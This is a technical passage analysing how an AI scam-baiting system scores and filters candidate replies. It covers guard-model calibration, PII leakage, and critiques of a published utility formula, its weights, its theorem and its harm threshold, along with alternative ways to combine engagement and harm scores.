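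$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)$$

where $M$ is the training procedure and ε is small. An observer of the finished model then learns little about whether any one person's conversations were used.

The differential privacy guarantee covers what the model learned in training. When the AI takes over a chat, its input includes the user's earlier messages, which may include a real address or part of an account number. The model can copy those details into a reply even if it never trained on that user's data. The low PII figures that Hossain and colleagues report for their differentially private models need to be tested separately, because the noise added in training gives no reason to expect replies to leave out such details.

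### How a guard model produces a probability

Guard models cover a wider range of harms than PII detectors, and their graded score comes from the probabilities behind the verdict. Before it picks a word, a language model gives every possible next word a raw score. If $z_u$ and $z_s$ are the raw scores of "unsafe" and "safe", the harm probability is

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}} = \sigma(z_u - z_s)$$

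For example, if the model puts 24% of its probability on "unsafe", 72% on "safe" and the rest on other words, then P(unsafe) is 0.24 / 0.96 = 0.25.

Hossain and colleagues' models write the PII risk score as digits instead of using this method, and nothing keeps the written number between 0 and 1. The conversations whose engagement scores averaged 36.4 had an average PII risk of 44.95.

The two kinds of score also measure different things. A guard's score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the reply breaks the policy, however serious the breach would be. A PII risk score of 0.3 means that the leak is mild, though it may be quite certain. Averaging the two scores, or applying one threshold to both, confuses probability with severity.

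LLaDA-Guard, the model that Lek and colleagues introduce, gets its probability in another way. It hides some of the reply's words and tries to restore them twice, first on the assumption that the reply is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is the difference in how well the two assumptions explain the text:

$$s = \log p(\text{reply}\mid\text{prompt, unsafe}) - \log p(\text{reply}\mid\text{prompt, safe})$$

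The probability of harm is then $\sigma(s)$ if safe and unsafe replies are equally common, which they usually aren't. If 5% of drafts are unsafe, Bayes' rule adds $\log(0.05/0.95)$, about −2.94, to the score. A score of 2 then means a 28% chance of harm instead of 88%.

### Comparing current guard models

Papers that introduce guard models usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe items that the guard flags). F1 scores are hard to compare across papers because the benchmarks can differ. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 92.1 for its larger model and 87.0 for PolyGuard-Qwen, the best rival model. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports 89.4 for PolyGuard-Qwen on a different set of benchmarks. PolyGuard-Qwen's two scores differ by 2.4 points, about half of HaloGuard's 5.1-point lead over it.

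These figures are also for prompts, but a system that filters its own drafts needs a guard that judges replies well. On replies, *GLiGuard* reports 82.7 for its own model, 84.1 for Qwen3Guard (2025) and 82.4 for WildGuard. GLiGuard's main advantage is speed. Its latency is up to 16.6 times lower than that of guards built on large language models, which matters when a phone has to score five drafts before every message.

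Lek and colleagues ran thirteen guards on the same data. The first two columns below show each guard's average results on the three benchmarks that contain replies. The last column shows how often each guard passed harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

| Guard | F1 on replies | Calibration error on replies | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
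| WildGuard 7B | 90.4 | 6.9% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.5 | 8.9% | 80.2% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 89.3 | 7.0% | 87.9% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 87.6 | 6.5% | 73.3% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 86.1 | 8.6% | 80.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.2 | 12.2% | 94.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 82.2 | 13.9% | 93.2% |

Lek and colleagues' full averages support their claim that LLaDA-Guard is the best overall on F1 and calibration. For replies alone, though, WildGuard (2024) has a higher F1 and about the same calibration error. Llama Guard 4 (2025) does no better than its predecessor. The top three are close enough that a different choice of benchmarks could reorder them, and Qwen3Guard does beat WildGuard in *GLiGuard*'s figures.

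Another test by Lek and colleagues is more directly relevant to a scam-baiter. They paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. A guard that classifies the reply rather than the prompt should give the same result both times. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use a separate template for classifying replies.

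In a scam conversation, almost every message from the other side is hostile, and all five drafts answer the same message, so a guard with this fault will tend to raise all five scores together. The drafts may keep their order, but a fixed threshold could remove all of them. Judging only the prompt doesn't work either. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), several classifiers trained on both prompts and replies reached an F1 of only 0.53 to 0.54 when they saw the prompt alone, and almost all of the best classifier's performance came from the reply.

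None of this shows how well a guard model would score a scam-baiter's drafts. The benchmarks mostly cover violence, hate, sexual content and similar harms, and a polite reply that gives away a real address would pass most of those policies.

### Calibration

A calibrated guard is right about as often as its confidence implies. If it gives a thousand replies a harm probability of 0.3, about 300 should be harmful. The calibration error in the table is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

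$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$, and $N$ is the total.

Early work on guard models focused on accuracy. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined the models' probabilities in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. According to Lek and colleagues' summary, the guards were overconfident on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and on replies from unfamiliar models. Both conditions apply to a scam-baiter, which faces a manipulative counterpart and scores text in the voice of a gullible victim. Hossain and colleagues took their thirteen general safety rules from the 2024 paper and used a training method meant to reduce overconfidence, but they don't report how well calibrated the resulting scores are.

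Temperature scaling, a common fix for poor calibration, divides $z_u - z_s$ by a constant $T$ fitted on labelled examples. With $T = 2$, a difference of 4 gives a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.98. The order of the replies stays the same, so scaling helps when filtering by a threshold but not when ranking by harm alone. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which covers guards for images and text, temperature scaling cut one guard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

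The same paper describes a guard that scaling can't easily fix. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, presumably because the reasoning had already determined the verdict. Moving δ from 0.4 to 0.8 would therefore change almost none of its decisions. When the guard was allowed to flag only 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

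Wording is another source of error. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) finds that guard scores shift when a reply is paraphrased without changing its meaning, and that smaller models are less consistent. If a system drafts five equally harmful versions of roughly the same message, the filter will therefore keep whichever one the guard underrates. *Guarding the Meaning* trains guards to score paraphrases alike and reports that this also improves calibration. *UniGuard* (2026) applies a related idea to the same case written in different formats. It trains the guard's confidence in one version towards the average probability that the guard assigns to the correct label in the other versions. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the target is 0.7.

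### Judging a reply by its consequences

All of these scorers look at what a reply contains. The alternative is to predict what the counterpart will do after reading it. If $a$ is a possible next action by the counterpart and $D(a)$ is the damage it would do, the harm of reply $g$ is

$$H(g) = \sum_a P(a \mid g)\,D(a)$$

Meta's Cicero, which the company described in *Science* in 2022, filtered out messages that would hurt its own position. Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. It planned its moves first and wrote messages that fitted the plan, so an honest message could warn a player whom Cicero was about to attack. To identify harmful messages, Cicero predicted how the other players would move after receiving each candidate and calculated how well its own planned move would then turn out.

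This approach needs no list of sensitive words. A message about an attack on Munich is useful when sent to an ally but disastrous when sent to Germany, and the prediction reflects that difference. It would also catch the leaking draft, because that draft makes the scammer more likely to press for the rest.

Meta could calculate the value of a position in Diplomacy because the game has fixed rules, a limited set of moves and a clear result. A scam-baiter has no such model of fraud. It would have to estimate how a partly revealed address changes the chance of identity theft next year, and a confident wrong estimate could be worse than a crude rule about addresses. Cicero's filter also protected only Cicero, so a scam-baiting filter with the same objective would allow a reply that protected the user but helped the scammer rob someone else.

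A limited version may still be practical. The system could predict a few scammer actions that are visible in the conversation, such as asking for a missing digit or referring to a relative by name, and treat a draft as more harmful if it makes these actions more likely.

### One harm score or several

Combining privacy loss, manipulation and help to the scammer into a single H gives the designer only one threshold to set and one score to explain. If the only possible response to harm is to discard the reply, the type of harm may not matter.

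Suppose a scammer asks where the user lives and demands a bank transfer. One draft says, "I'm in Chicago, which branch are you calling from?", and the user does live in Chicago. Another says, "My bank stopped a transfer like this once, but they let it through when I said it was for my nephew." This story is invented, so it reveals nothing about the user, but it suggests a lie that the scammer can teach to the next victim. If both drafts get an H of 0.3, the first for privacy and the second for help to the scammer, both pass when the limit is 0.4.

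The system should treat the two drafts differently. It can repair the first by replacing Chicago with the fictional victim's home town, which removes the harm to the user and keeps the question that makes the scammer reply. The second draft's harm lies in the method, so changing names won't help and the system should drop it. A user who has agreed to scam-baiting can reasonably accept a small risk to their own privacy from the first draft, but can't accept the second draft's risk on behalf of the scammer's next target.

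A single H also doesn't show how the scores for the separate harms were combined. If a reply scores 0.3 for each of the three harms, the maximum is 0.3, which passes the filter, but the sum is 0.9, which fails. If the scores are independent probabilities, the chance of at least one harm is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 0.66, which also fails. A model that outputs only H has learned some unknown mixture of these rules from its training labels. H also cannot be calibrated, because there is no single event that should happen in 30% of cases where H is 0.3.

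Scoring each harm separately requires labelled data and a threshold for each score, and the false positives accumulate. If three independent filters each remove 5% of harmless drafts, together they remove about 14%. These mistakes are worse for an assistant than for a scam-baiter, so an assistant has more reason to use one score for harms that call for the same response.

For the scam-baiter, it seems worth scoring at least privacy loss separately from help to the scammer. The privacy score can then trigger a substitution of details from the fictional identity, while the other score triggers a rejection of the reply. Manipulation is harder to score because the system deliberately manipulates scammers by stringing them along. The manipulation score should therefore cover only other people, including an innocent person whom the detector has mistaken for a scammer.

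## Combining the scores into one utility

When no draft is both the most engaging and the least harmful, the utility function determines how much engagement the system gives up to reduce harm. With the weights its designers recommend, the scam-baiter's function ranks replies mostly by engagement, even though it appears strict about harm.

### The scam-baiter's formula

Hossain and colleagues score each candidate reply $g$ as

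$$f(g) = \alpha\log\big(1+E(g)\big) - \gamma\,H(g)^2$$

where α and γ are positive weights. A reply whose harm score exceeds the threshold gets a utility of minus infinity instead, so it can never win.

They subtract risk from benefit because that is the usual form in decision theory, and they use a logarithm because extra engagement matters less once a reply is already engaging. They square the harm score to penalise harm heavily, arguing that even moderate harm can have serious consequences. They treat a reply with positive utility as acceptable, and one at or below zero as too risky or too dull.

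Another criterion, listed elsewhere in the paper, is whether the reply distracts, confuses or stalls the scammer. The formula has no term for this, so it affects the utility only as far as E captures it.

### What the logarithm and the square do

For E between 0 and 1, $\log(1+E)$ is almost a straight line. With natural logarithms, it rises from 0 to 0.69 and never differs by more than 0.06 from the straight line joining its endpoints. Hossain and colleagues expect the logarithm to favour moderately engaging replies over verbose or repetitive ones, but it can't, because $\log(1+E)$ always increases with E. Among equally harmful drafts, the one with the highest E ranks first with or without the logarithm.

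The square matters more, and it works against the stated aim because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. The table compares the square with a linear penalty and with $-\ln(1-H)$, which is actually aggressive.

| H | $H^2$ | Linear | $-\ln(1-H)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.61 |

The filter has already removed every reply with H above 0.4, so the range where the squared penalty is steeper than the linear one (H > 0.5) never affects a choice. Among the remaining replies, with α = 2 and γ = 1, harm can lower the utility by at most 0.16, while engagement can raise it by up to 1.39.

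Squaring H helps if a scorer tends to give harmless replies scores of 0.05 or 0.1, because the square stops this noise from affecting the ranking. It makes less sense if H is the probability of some fixed loss. A 20% chance of losing the money is twice as bad as a 10% chance, but squaring makes the penalty four times as large. Squaring also reduces the total penalty for a leak spread over several replies. Two replies with an H of 0.2 receive a total penalty of 0.08, while one reply with an H of 0.4 receives 0.16, so the penalty does less to stop a scammer who collects an account number in pieces.

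### The same replies under different weights

Hossain and colleagues illustrate the formula with α = 1, γ = 5 and natural logarithms. Their examples are the lively, leaking and dull drafts, plus a reply that reveals a full social security number (E = 0.2, H = 0.8). But they recommend α = 2 and γ = 1 for their experiments. The table shows the utility of each reply under both pairs of weights.

| Draft | α = 1, γ = 5 (natural log) | α = 2, γ = 1 (natural log) | α = 2, γ = 1 (base 10) |
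|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 0.59 | 1.27 | 0.55 |
| Leaking | −0.61 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Dull | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Social security number | −3.02 | −0.28 | −0.48 |

With the weights from the illustration, the dull draft scores higher than the leaking one, which falls below zero. With the recommended weights, the leaking draft scores much higher than the dull one, so if the model fails to write a lively draft, only the filter stops the leak.

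Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes the utilities but not their order, so the ranking depends only on the ratio γ/α. This ratio is 5 in the illustration and 0.5 in the recommendation, so the recommendation gives harm a tenth of the relative weight. The leaking and dull drafts tie at a ratio of about 2.3.

Zero also stops working as the threshold for an acceptable reply when the weights change. With α = 2, γ = 1 and natural logarithms, any reply with an E above about 0.65 has positive utility even when its harm score is 1. Since the paper treats positive utility as acceptable, a sufficiently engaging reply would be acceptable however harmful it was.

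### Where the recommended weights came from

Hossain and colleagues chose the weights with a grid search, trying all sixteen pairs with α and γ each set to 0.5, 1, 2 or 5. The search uses base-10 logarithms, while the worked examples use natural ones. The formula has only "log", with no base specified.

A base-10 logarithm is the natural logarithm divided by about 2.3, so switching to natural logarithms is equivalent to multiplying α by 2.3. An engineer who copied the recommended weights into a program would probably get natural logarithms, because "log" means natural logarithm in most programming languages. Engagement would then count more than twice as much relative to harm as it did in the search. The dull draft scores higher than the leaking one under ten of the sixteen pairs in base 10, but under only four with natural logarithms. Under the recommended pair, the leaking draft scores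 higher with either base.

The argument for the recommended pair is also weak. Hossain and colleagues prefer it partly because it gives engaging, safe replies a high utility (0.596, against 0.149 when α is 0.5) and keeps the utility of an average reply above zero, at 0.087. But a higher utility doesn't mean a better choice of reply. By the same standard, α = 5 and γ = 0.5 would be better, with 0.713 for the average reply, even though that pair hardly penalises harm. They also drew 5,000 random pairs of E and H and took the shape of the results, with a mean near zero, as support for the weights, but with natural logarithms that mean would be about 0.44.

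The paper describes another search, on 1,000 held-out conversations, for a balance between conversation length and outcomes such as leaking no PII. This is a much better way to choose weights because it is based on what the chosen replies do. But Hossain and colleagues give utilities for selected values of E and H, which don't show how the other pairs of weights did on the conversations.

### How much engagement pays for harm

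The weights are easier to judge as a price. Take a harmless reply with an E of 0.5. A more harmful reply has the same utility when its engagement $E'$ satisfies

$$1+E' = 1.5\,e^{\gamma H^2/\alpha}$$

The table shows the engagement that a reply needs to match the harmless one.

| Rule | Needed at H = 0.1 | Needed at H = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2, γ = 1 (natural log) | 0.508 | 0.625 |
| α = 2, γ = 1 (base 10) | 0.517 | 0.803 |
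| α = 1, γ = 5 (natural log) | 0.577 | Impossible |
| Plain subtraction, $E - H$ | 0.600 | 0.900 |

With the recommended weights and natural logarithms, an extra 0.125 of engagement offsets the highest harm score that the filter allows, and less than 0.01 offsets a harm score of 0.1. No engagement scorer is precise to 0.01, least of all one trained on labels copied from whole conversations to single messages, so random error in E will often outweigh a real difference in harm. Plain subtraction with equal weights penalizes harm far more than the formula designed to be aggressive.

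Hossain and colleagues say on their project page that the system sends the "safest, most engaging reply". The formula guarantees this only when one draft scores best on both engagement and harm. For example, with the recommended weights, a surviving draft with E = 0.7 and H = 0.39 has a utility of 0.91, so the system sends it instead of a less harmful draft with E = 0.5 and H = 0, which has a utility of 0.81.

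### The claimed theorem

The paper also presents a theorem about the scammer's reaction. In "Theorem 1", the probability that the scammer's next message continues the scam is inversely proportional to the utility of the reply:

$$P\big(S(m_{t+1})=1 \mid f\big) \propto \frac{1}{f}$$

Hossain and colleagues assume that the likelihood of a scam in the next message falls as the reply's utility rises. Their theorem restates this assumption and adds a specific curve. They describe six kinds of reply and how a scammer would probably react to each, but they don't derive the curve. These descriptions contain no data, and even if they were all accurate, they would fit many other decreasing curves, such as $e^{-f}$, equally well.

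The chosen curve can't be a probability in general, because it is infinite when $f$ is zero and negative when $f$ is negative, as it is for the leaking draft in the paper's example. It also gives strange results for positive utilities. With the weights from the illustration, the lively draft has about 13 times the utility of the dull one, so the scam would be 13 times as likely to continue after the dull draft, "Hmm, not sure". Since no probability can exceed 1, the scam could have at most an 8% chance of continuing after the lively draft. But that draft's engagement score E, which is supposed to be the likelihood that the scammer keeps interacting, is 0.9. The two figures are consistent only if the scammer keeps chatting but stops trying to get money.

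One of the six descriptions contradicts the theorem. A reply of "Not interested" has low utility, so according to the theorem the scam should be likely to continue, but Hossain and colleagues expect the scammer to give up. And if the theorem were true, the highest-ranked reply would be the one most likely to end the scam. The researchers do say that engaging, harmless replies frustrate scammers until they drop out, but this conflicts with the aim of wasting as much of the scammer's time as possible.

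The ranking doesn't depend on the theorem, so the formula can be useful without it. A testable replacement would be $P = \sigma(a - bf)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Fitting $a$ and $b$ to real conversations would show whether higher utility makes scammers leave sooner ($b > 0$) or stay longer ($b < 0$).

### Putting the scores on one scale

Weights mean little unless the scores share a scale. If E ran from 0 to 100 and H from 0 to 1, equal weights would make harm almost irrelevant. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports this problem when training a language model on two rewards, one between 0 and 1 and the other on a scale that depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. When the raw rewards were added, the second had roughly ten times as much influence, and accuracy suffered.

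Scores with a shared range can still influence the ranking unequally, because a score affects the ranking only as far as it varies between drafts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, warns that a term with high variance can dominate a sum despite a small weight. If five drafts have engagement scores from 0.3 to 0.9 but harm scores from 0.28 to 0.32, engagement will decide the ranking under almost any weights.

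The usual remedy is to convert each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

*GDPO* shows that different combinations of rewards can become indistinguishable when the training procedure adds them first and then normalises the total. Suppose there are two rewards, and one reply earns 0 on both while another earns 1 on only one of them. The normalised totals are −1 and 1. If the better reply earns 1 on both rewards, the totals are still −1 and 1, so the model gets no extra credit for the second success. Normalising each reward before adding them keeps the two cases distinct. Normalising the total doesn't affect the choice among finished drafts, because it leaves their order unchanged.

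Normalising harm scores across the five drafts would be dangerous, though. If four drafts have a harm score of 0.01 and one has 0.02, the last has a z-score of 2. It would have the same z-score if the other four had 0.1 and it had 0.9. The formula would then penalise a trivial difference as heavily as a disastrous leak. And if all five drafts were dangerous, the least dangerous would look good. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) normalises three rewards separately in this way, but adds a veto to catch outputs that exploit the scoring. A scam-baiter's filter should likewise use the raw harm score.

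It is safer to measure each score's spread once, on a large sample, and then keep it fixed. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) sets its initial weights this way, using about 5% of the training data. It weights each reward by $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the reward's standard deviation, doubles the weight of the most important reward, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If engagement had a standard deviation of 0.1 and harm 0.2, the starting weights would be 10 and 5. Doubling the weight for harm would make both 10, or 0.5 each after rescaling.

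The doubling step is important because scaling the scores to equal spread only puts them in comparable units, and the designer still has to decide how much each one matters. *What Broke & Why* describes experiments in which normalising every reward separately gave a correct answer no more weight than a lack of redundancy, and the model stopped prioritising correct answers.

That decision would be easier if the scores had real units. If E were a calibrated probability that the scammer replies and H a calibrated probability that the user loses an account number, γ/α in a linear formula would be the number of scammer replies worth one lost account number. Most users would put that number in the thousands at least, far above the ratio of the recommended weights.

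### What a linear sum can't select

With good scales and weights, the designer could drop the curves and use the linear score $E - \lambda H$. This is easy to explain, but some reasonable replies can never win under it. Consider three drafts that all pass the filter:

| Draft | E | H |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bold | 0.9 | 0.4 |

All three drafts are on the Pareto front, since each step up in engagement brings more harm. The moderate draft beats the cautious one only if $0.4 - 0.2\lambda > 0.1$, which requires λ to be below 1.5. It beats the bold one only if $0.4 - 0.2\lambda > 0.9 - 0.4\lambda$, which requires λ to be above 2.5. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the linear rule never sends the moderate draft. It sends the bold draft when λ is below 2 and the cautious one when λ is above 2, so a designer who slowly raised λ would see the system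 switch directly from the bold draft to the cautious one.

On a graph of engagement against harm, a straight line from the cautious draft to the bold one passes through E = 0.5 at H = 0.2. The moderate draft lies below this line, so a weighted sum can never select it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) states more generally that where the front is not convex, there are optimal points that no weighted sum can select.

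A coin toss between the cautious and bold drafts has the same average harm as the moderate draft and more average engagement, so a designer who cares only about averages over thousands of conversations loses little without the moderate draft. But each user gets only one reply, and the coin toss exposes half of the users to twice the harm of the moderate draft, which matters if the designer cares about harm to individual users.

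The curves in the scam-baiter's formula help here. With natural logarithms, it selects the moderate draft when γ/α is between about 2.5 and 6.0. The illustration's ratio of 5 falls in that range, but at the recommended ratio of 0.5 the formula selects the bold draft. The formula is still a weighted sum of transformed scores, so it cannot select some drafts on the front. If the moderate draft had an E of 0.2 and an H of 0.3, for example, it would be on the front, but no positive weights would select it.

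### Other ways to combine the scores

*SURF* (2026), a paper on exploring the whole Pareto front, lists several standard alternatives to the linear sum. One optimises a single score while keeping the others within limits, as the safety filter does. Another, Tchebycheff scalarisation, multiplies each score's shortfall from its ideal value by a weight, then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Suppose the ideal reply has E = 1 and H = 0, and harm counts double. The largest weighted shortfalls are then 0.9 for the cautious draft, 0.6 for the moderate one and 0.8 for the bold one, so the moderate draft wins.

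The next table applies this and other rules to the same three drafts.

| Rule | Cautious | Moderate | Bold | Reply sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E - H$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Bold |
| $E - 3H$ | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 | Cautious |
| Utility, α = 2, γ = 1 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 1.12 | Bold |
| Utility, α = 1, γ = 5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.16 | Moderate |
| Product, $E(1-H)$ | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.54 | Bold |
| Worse of $E$ and $1-H$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Bold |
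| Largest shortfall, harm doubled (lower is better) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Moderate |
| Least harm first, then engagement | – | – | – | Cautious |

**Products.** If E and H were independent probabilities, $E(1-H)$ would be the chance that a reply keeps the scammer talking and does no harm. The product is zero if a reply fails completely on either score. *SafeSearch* (2025) uses a product to train search agents on potentially harmful requests. It multiplies a safety label of 0 or 1 by a helpfulness rating from 1 to 4, so every safe reply scores higher than every unsafe one. With graded scores, a product can rank a harmful reply above a safer one. The leaking draft scores 0.45 and the dull draft 0.09.

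Reward models can output any number, so their scores need converting before multiplication makes sense. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts a reference value from each reward, then applies the logistic function and a logarithm:

$$u = \log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Adding these transformed rewards is equivalent to multiplying the values of σ, and the sum corresponds to the reply being good on every property at once. For example, one reply might beat the reference by 1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it by 3 on helpfulness but falls short by 1 on harmlessness. Their plain sums are both 2, but the products of their σ values are 0.53 and 0.26, so the balanced reply scores higher.

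Another option is **lexical order**, which ranks drafts by safety and uses engagement only to break ties. *SPA* (2025) frames alignment this way, with harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, but finds it infeasible to optimise a model fully for one before starting on the other, so it approximates the order by training on pairs of replies. Sorting five finished drafts is much simpler, but exact ties are rare among graded scores, so a dull draft with an H of 0.09 would rank above a lively one with an H of 0.10.

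Coarser safety labels solve this. A baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) labels each reply as harmless or not. If two replies are both harmless, it ranks the more helpful one higher. Otherwise, it ranks the less harmful one higher. This rule places the lively draft above the dull one, and both above the leaking one if that is labeled harmful. LaMDA similarly combines a safety threshold with a quality ranking.

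A designer can also choose the reply whose weakest score is highest. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea while a model is writing. It treats decoding as a game in which an adversary puts weight on the objectives where the model is doing worst, and the model picks its output to do as well as possible under those weights. On several alignment datasets, with up to ten objectives, the method had better worst-case rewards than the alternatives it was tested against.

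For the scam-baiter, this rule is less cautious than its name suggests. The dull draft's lowest score is 0.1, for engagement, and the leaking draft's is 0.5, for safety, so the rule selects the leaking draft. It gives the same weight to boring the scammer as to exposing the user. The rule is better suited to an assistant whose objectives all protect the user or the public.

One corrupted score can also decide the outcome under any rule that picks the highest total. Suppose the scam-baiter's model outputs an engagement score of 90 instead of 0.90. With the recommended weights and natural logarithms, that score would add about 9 to the utility, while the harm term can subtract at most 1. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) proves that comparing candidates in pairs limits how far a corrupted score can shift the result, whereas picking the maximum does not. Its full method reduced judge-scored toxicity by 47%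 compared with a baseline that picks one candidate deterministically. Pairwise comparison wouldn't correct a scorer that consistently rates leaks as engaging, because the leaking drafts would still win on engagement.

### Separate terms for harm and privacy

The utility can also keep privacy loss apart from other harm, with a weight for each:

$$f = \alpha E - \gamma_H H - \gamma_P P$$

Here $P$ is the privacy score. Its separate weight lets the designer be strict about the user's account number without being equally strict about a rude remark to the scammer. But if $H$ already includes privacy loss, as it does in the scam-baiter's definition, the formula counts the same leak twice. With both weights at 1, a leak that scores 0.5 on both $H$ and $P$ lowers the utility by 1.0.

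The same thing happens in training. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026) explain in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that adding correlated rewards counts their shared variation once for each reward that carries it. They study a correction called whitening, which transforms the normalised rewards into uncorrelated ones before adding them. This can overcorrect. If two rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and weights of 1 and 0.5, whitening changes the effective weights on the original rewards to about 1.33 and −0.25, so the system would push the second reward in the wrong direction. Olaleye and colleagues saw this in a mathematics experiment with two nearly identical rewards, where training drove down the one with the lighter weight. For a scam-baiter, a negative weight on the privacy penalty would reward leaks. It's simpler to define H so that it excludes privacy, then check on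 sample replies that the two scores are no longer correlated.

Separate terms can also interfere with each other. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant with one reward for safety and another for helpfulness, and restricts the second so that it can't undermine the first. On harmful requests, only the safety reward applies, and it favours refusal. On harmless ones, the safety reward penalises refusal, and answers of above-average helpfulness get a bonus. Below-average answers get neither a bonus nor a penalty. If they were penalised, a poor answer to a harmless question could score below a refusal, for example if refusing lost 1 point and the answer were 1.5 standard deviations below average.

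*What Broke & Why* recommends a stricter version that gives credit for secondary qualities only when the answer is correct. Under the plain sum, its model learned to collect the secondary rewards while its accuracy fell. For a scam-baiter, the equivalent is to count engagement only for replies that pass the filter.

### Ranking the replies that pass

After filtering, the scam-baiter may not need a complicated formula. A simple rule would be to keep every remaining draft whose engagement is within, say, 0.1 of the best, and send the least harmful of them. Suppose one draft has E = 0.90 and H = 0.20, and another has E = 0.85 and H = 0. With the recommended weights, the first scores 1.24 and the second 1.23, so the scam-baiter would send the first. Under the simple rule it would send the second, which is surely right, since the difference in engagement is probably noise. The margin should reflect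 the engagement scorer's typical error.

This rule doesn't help when the gap in engagement is wide, as it is between the cautious and bold drafts. The designer then has to choose a weight for harm, or derive one from a cap on expected harm. A linear penalty on calibrated scores, with privacy as its own term, makes that weight explicit, and occasionally missing a compromise reply seems a minor loss for a user. An assistant can use the same approach with helpfulness in place of engagement, but it should use a narrower margin because a less helpful reply leaves an honest user worse off.

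## Setting the safety filter and the fallback

Under the recommended weights, a reply that hints at the user's bank details outranks a dull but harmless one. The scam-baiter's safety therefore depends almost entirely on its filter. The designer has to choose the filter's threshold and decide what the system does when every draft fails the filter.

### What minus infinity does

Hossain and colleagues write the filter as an exception to the utility function:

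$$f(g) = -\infty \quad \text{if } H(g) > \delta$$

However engaging the reply is, its utility stays at minus infinity, so it can't beat any draft that passes.

A penalty much smaller than minus infinity would usually have the same effect. With the recommended weights and natural logarithms, engagement can add at most 1.39 to the utility, so subtracting 1.4 from every draft above the threshold would rank it below every draft that passes. Minus infinity matters when the engagement score is corrupt, because a misread score of 90 would outweigh a penalty of 1.4. It also matters when all five drafts are above the threshold. A finite penalty would still rank them, and the system would send whichever harmful draft came top, whereas minus infinity makes all five tie, so the system needs a fallback.

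A program has to handle the case where every draft is rejected explicitly. When all the values in a list are equal, NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, returns the first as the maximum, so a careless implementation would send the first of five rejected drafts. An unreadable harm score can also let a draft through. If the program stores the score as "not a number", the test $H > 0.4$ is false, the draft passes, and NumPy then treats its utility as the maximum. The scam-baiter's models write their scores as text, and the scores sometimes fall far outside the scale, so the filter should reject any draft that lacks a harm score between 0 and 1.

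### Where 0.4 came from

Hossain and colleagues describe the choice of δ in two ways. In the discussion section, they say that they tuned all three of the system's thresholds, δ and two for the scam detector, by grid search on 1,000 validation samples to find the best trade-off between engagement and risk. In the implementation appendix, they use the grid search on 1,000 conversations to select the weights α and γ, but they define both detector thresholds as 0.7 and δ as 0.4. The paper doesn't compare 0.4 with other values, so it isn't clear how many leaks a limit of 0.3 would have prevented, or how many good replies it would have rejected.

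The validation conversations also came from four datasets of dialogues written by language models, so a threshold that works well on them may not suit real scammers.

In the appendices, Hossain and colleagues also relate δ to the distribution of utility scores, using the 5,000 random pairs of E and H that they offer in support of the weights. They treat a utility of 0.44 as equivalent to a harm limit of 0.4, observe that only a few pairs exceed 0.44, and take this as a sign that the function is selective.

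The figure of 0.44 matches what the base-10 formula gives for a reply with the highest possible engagement and a harm score of exactly 0.4:

$$2\log_{10}(1+1) - 0.4^2 \approx 0.44$$

Any reply with a utility above 0.44 must therefore have a harm score below 0.4, but the reverse isn't true. If E and H are uniformly random, 40% of pairs pass the harm filter, but only about 9% have a utility above 0.44.

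This passage can't justify the choice of 0.4 as the limit. Its utility calculation assumes 0.4, and random pairs contain no information about how often real drafts leak. With uniform scores, a limit of 0.2 would pass 20% of pairs and a limit of 0.6 would pass 60%, but those pass rates wouldn't show which limit was better.

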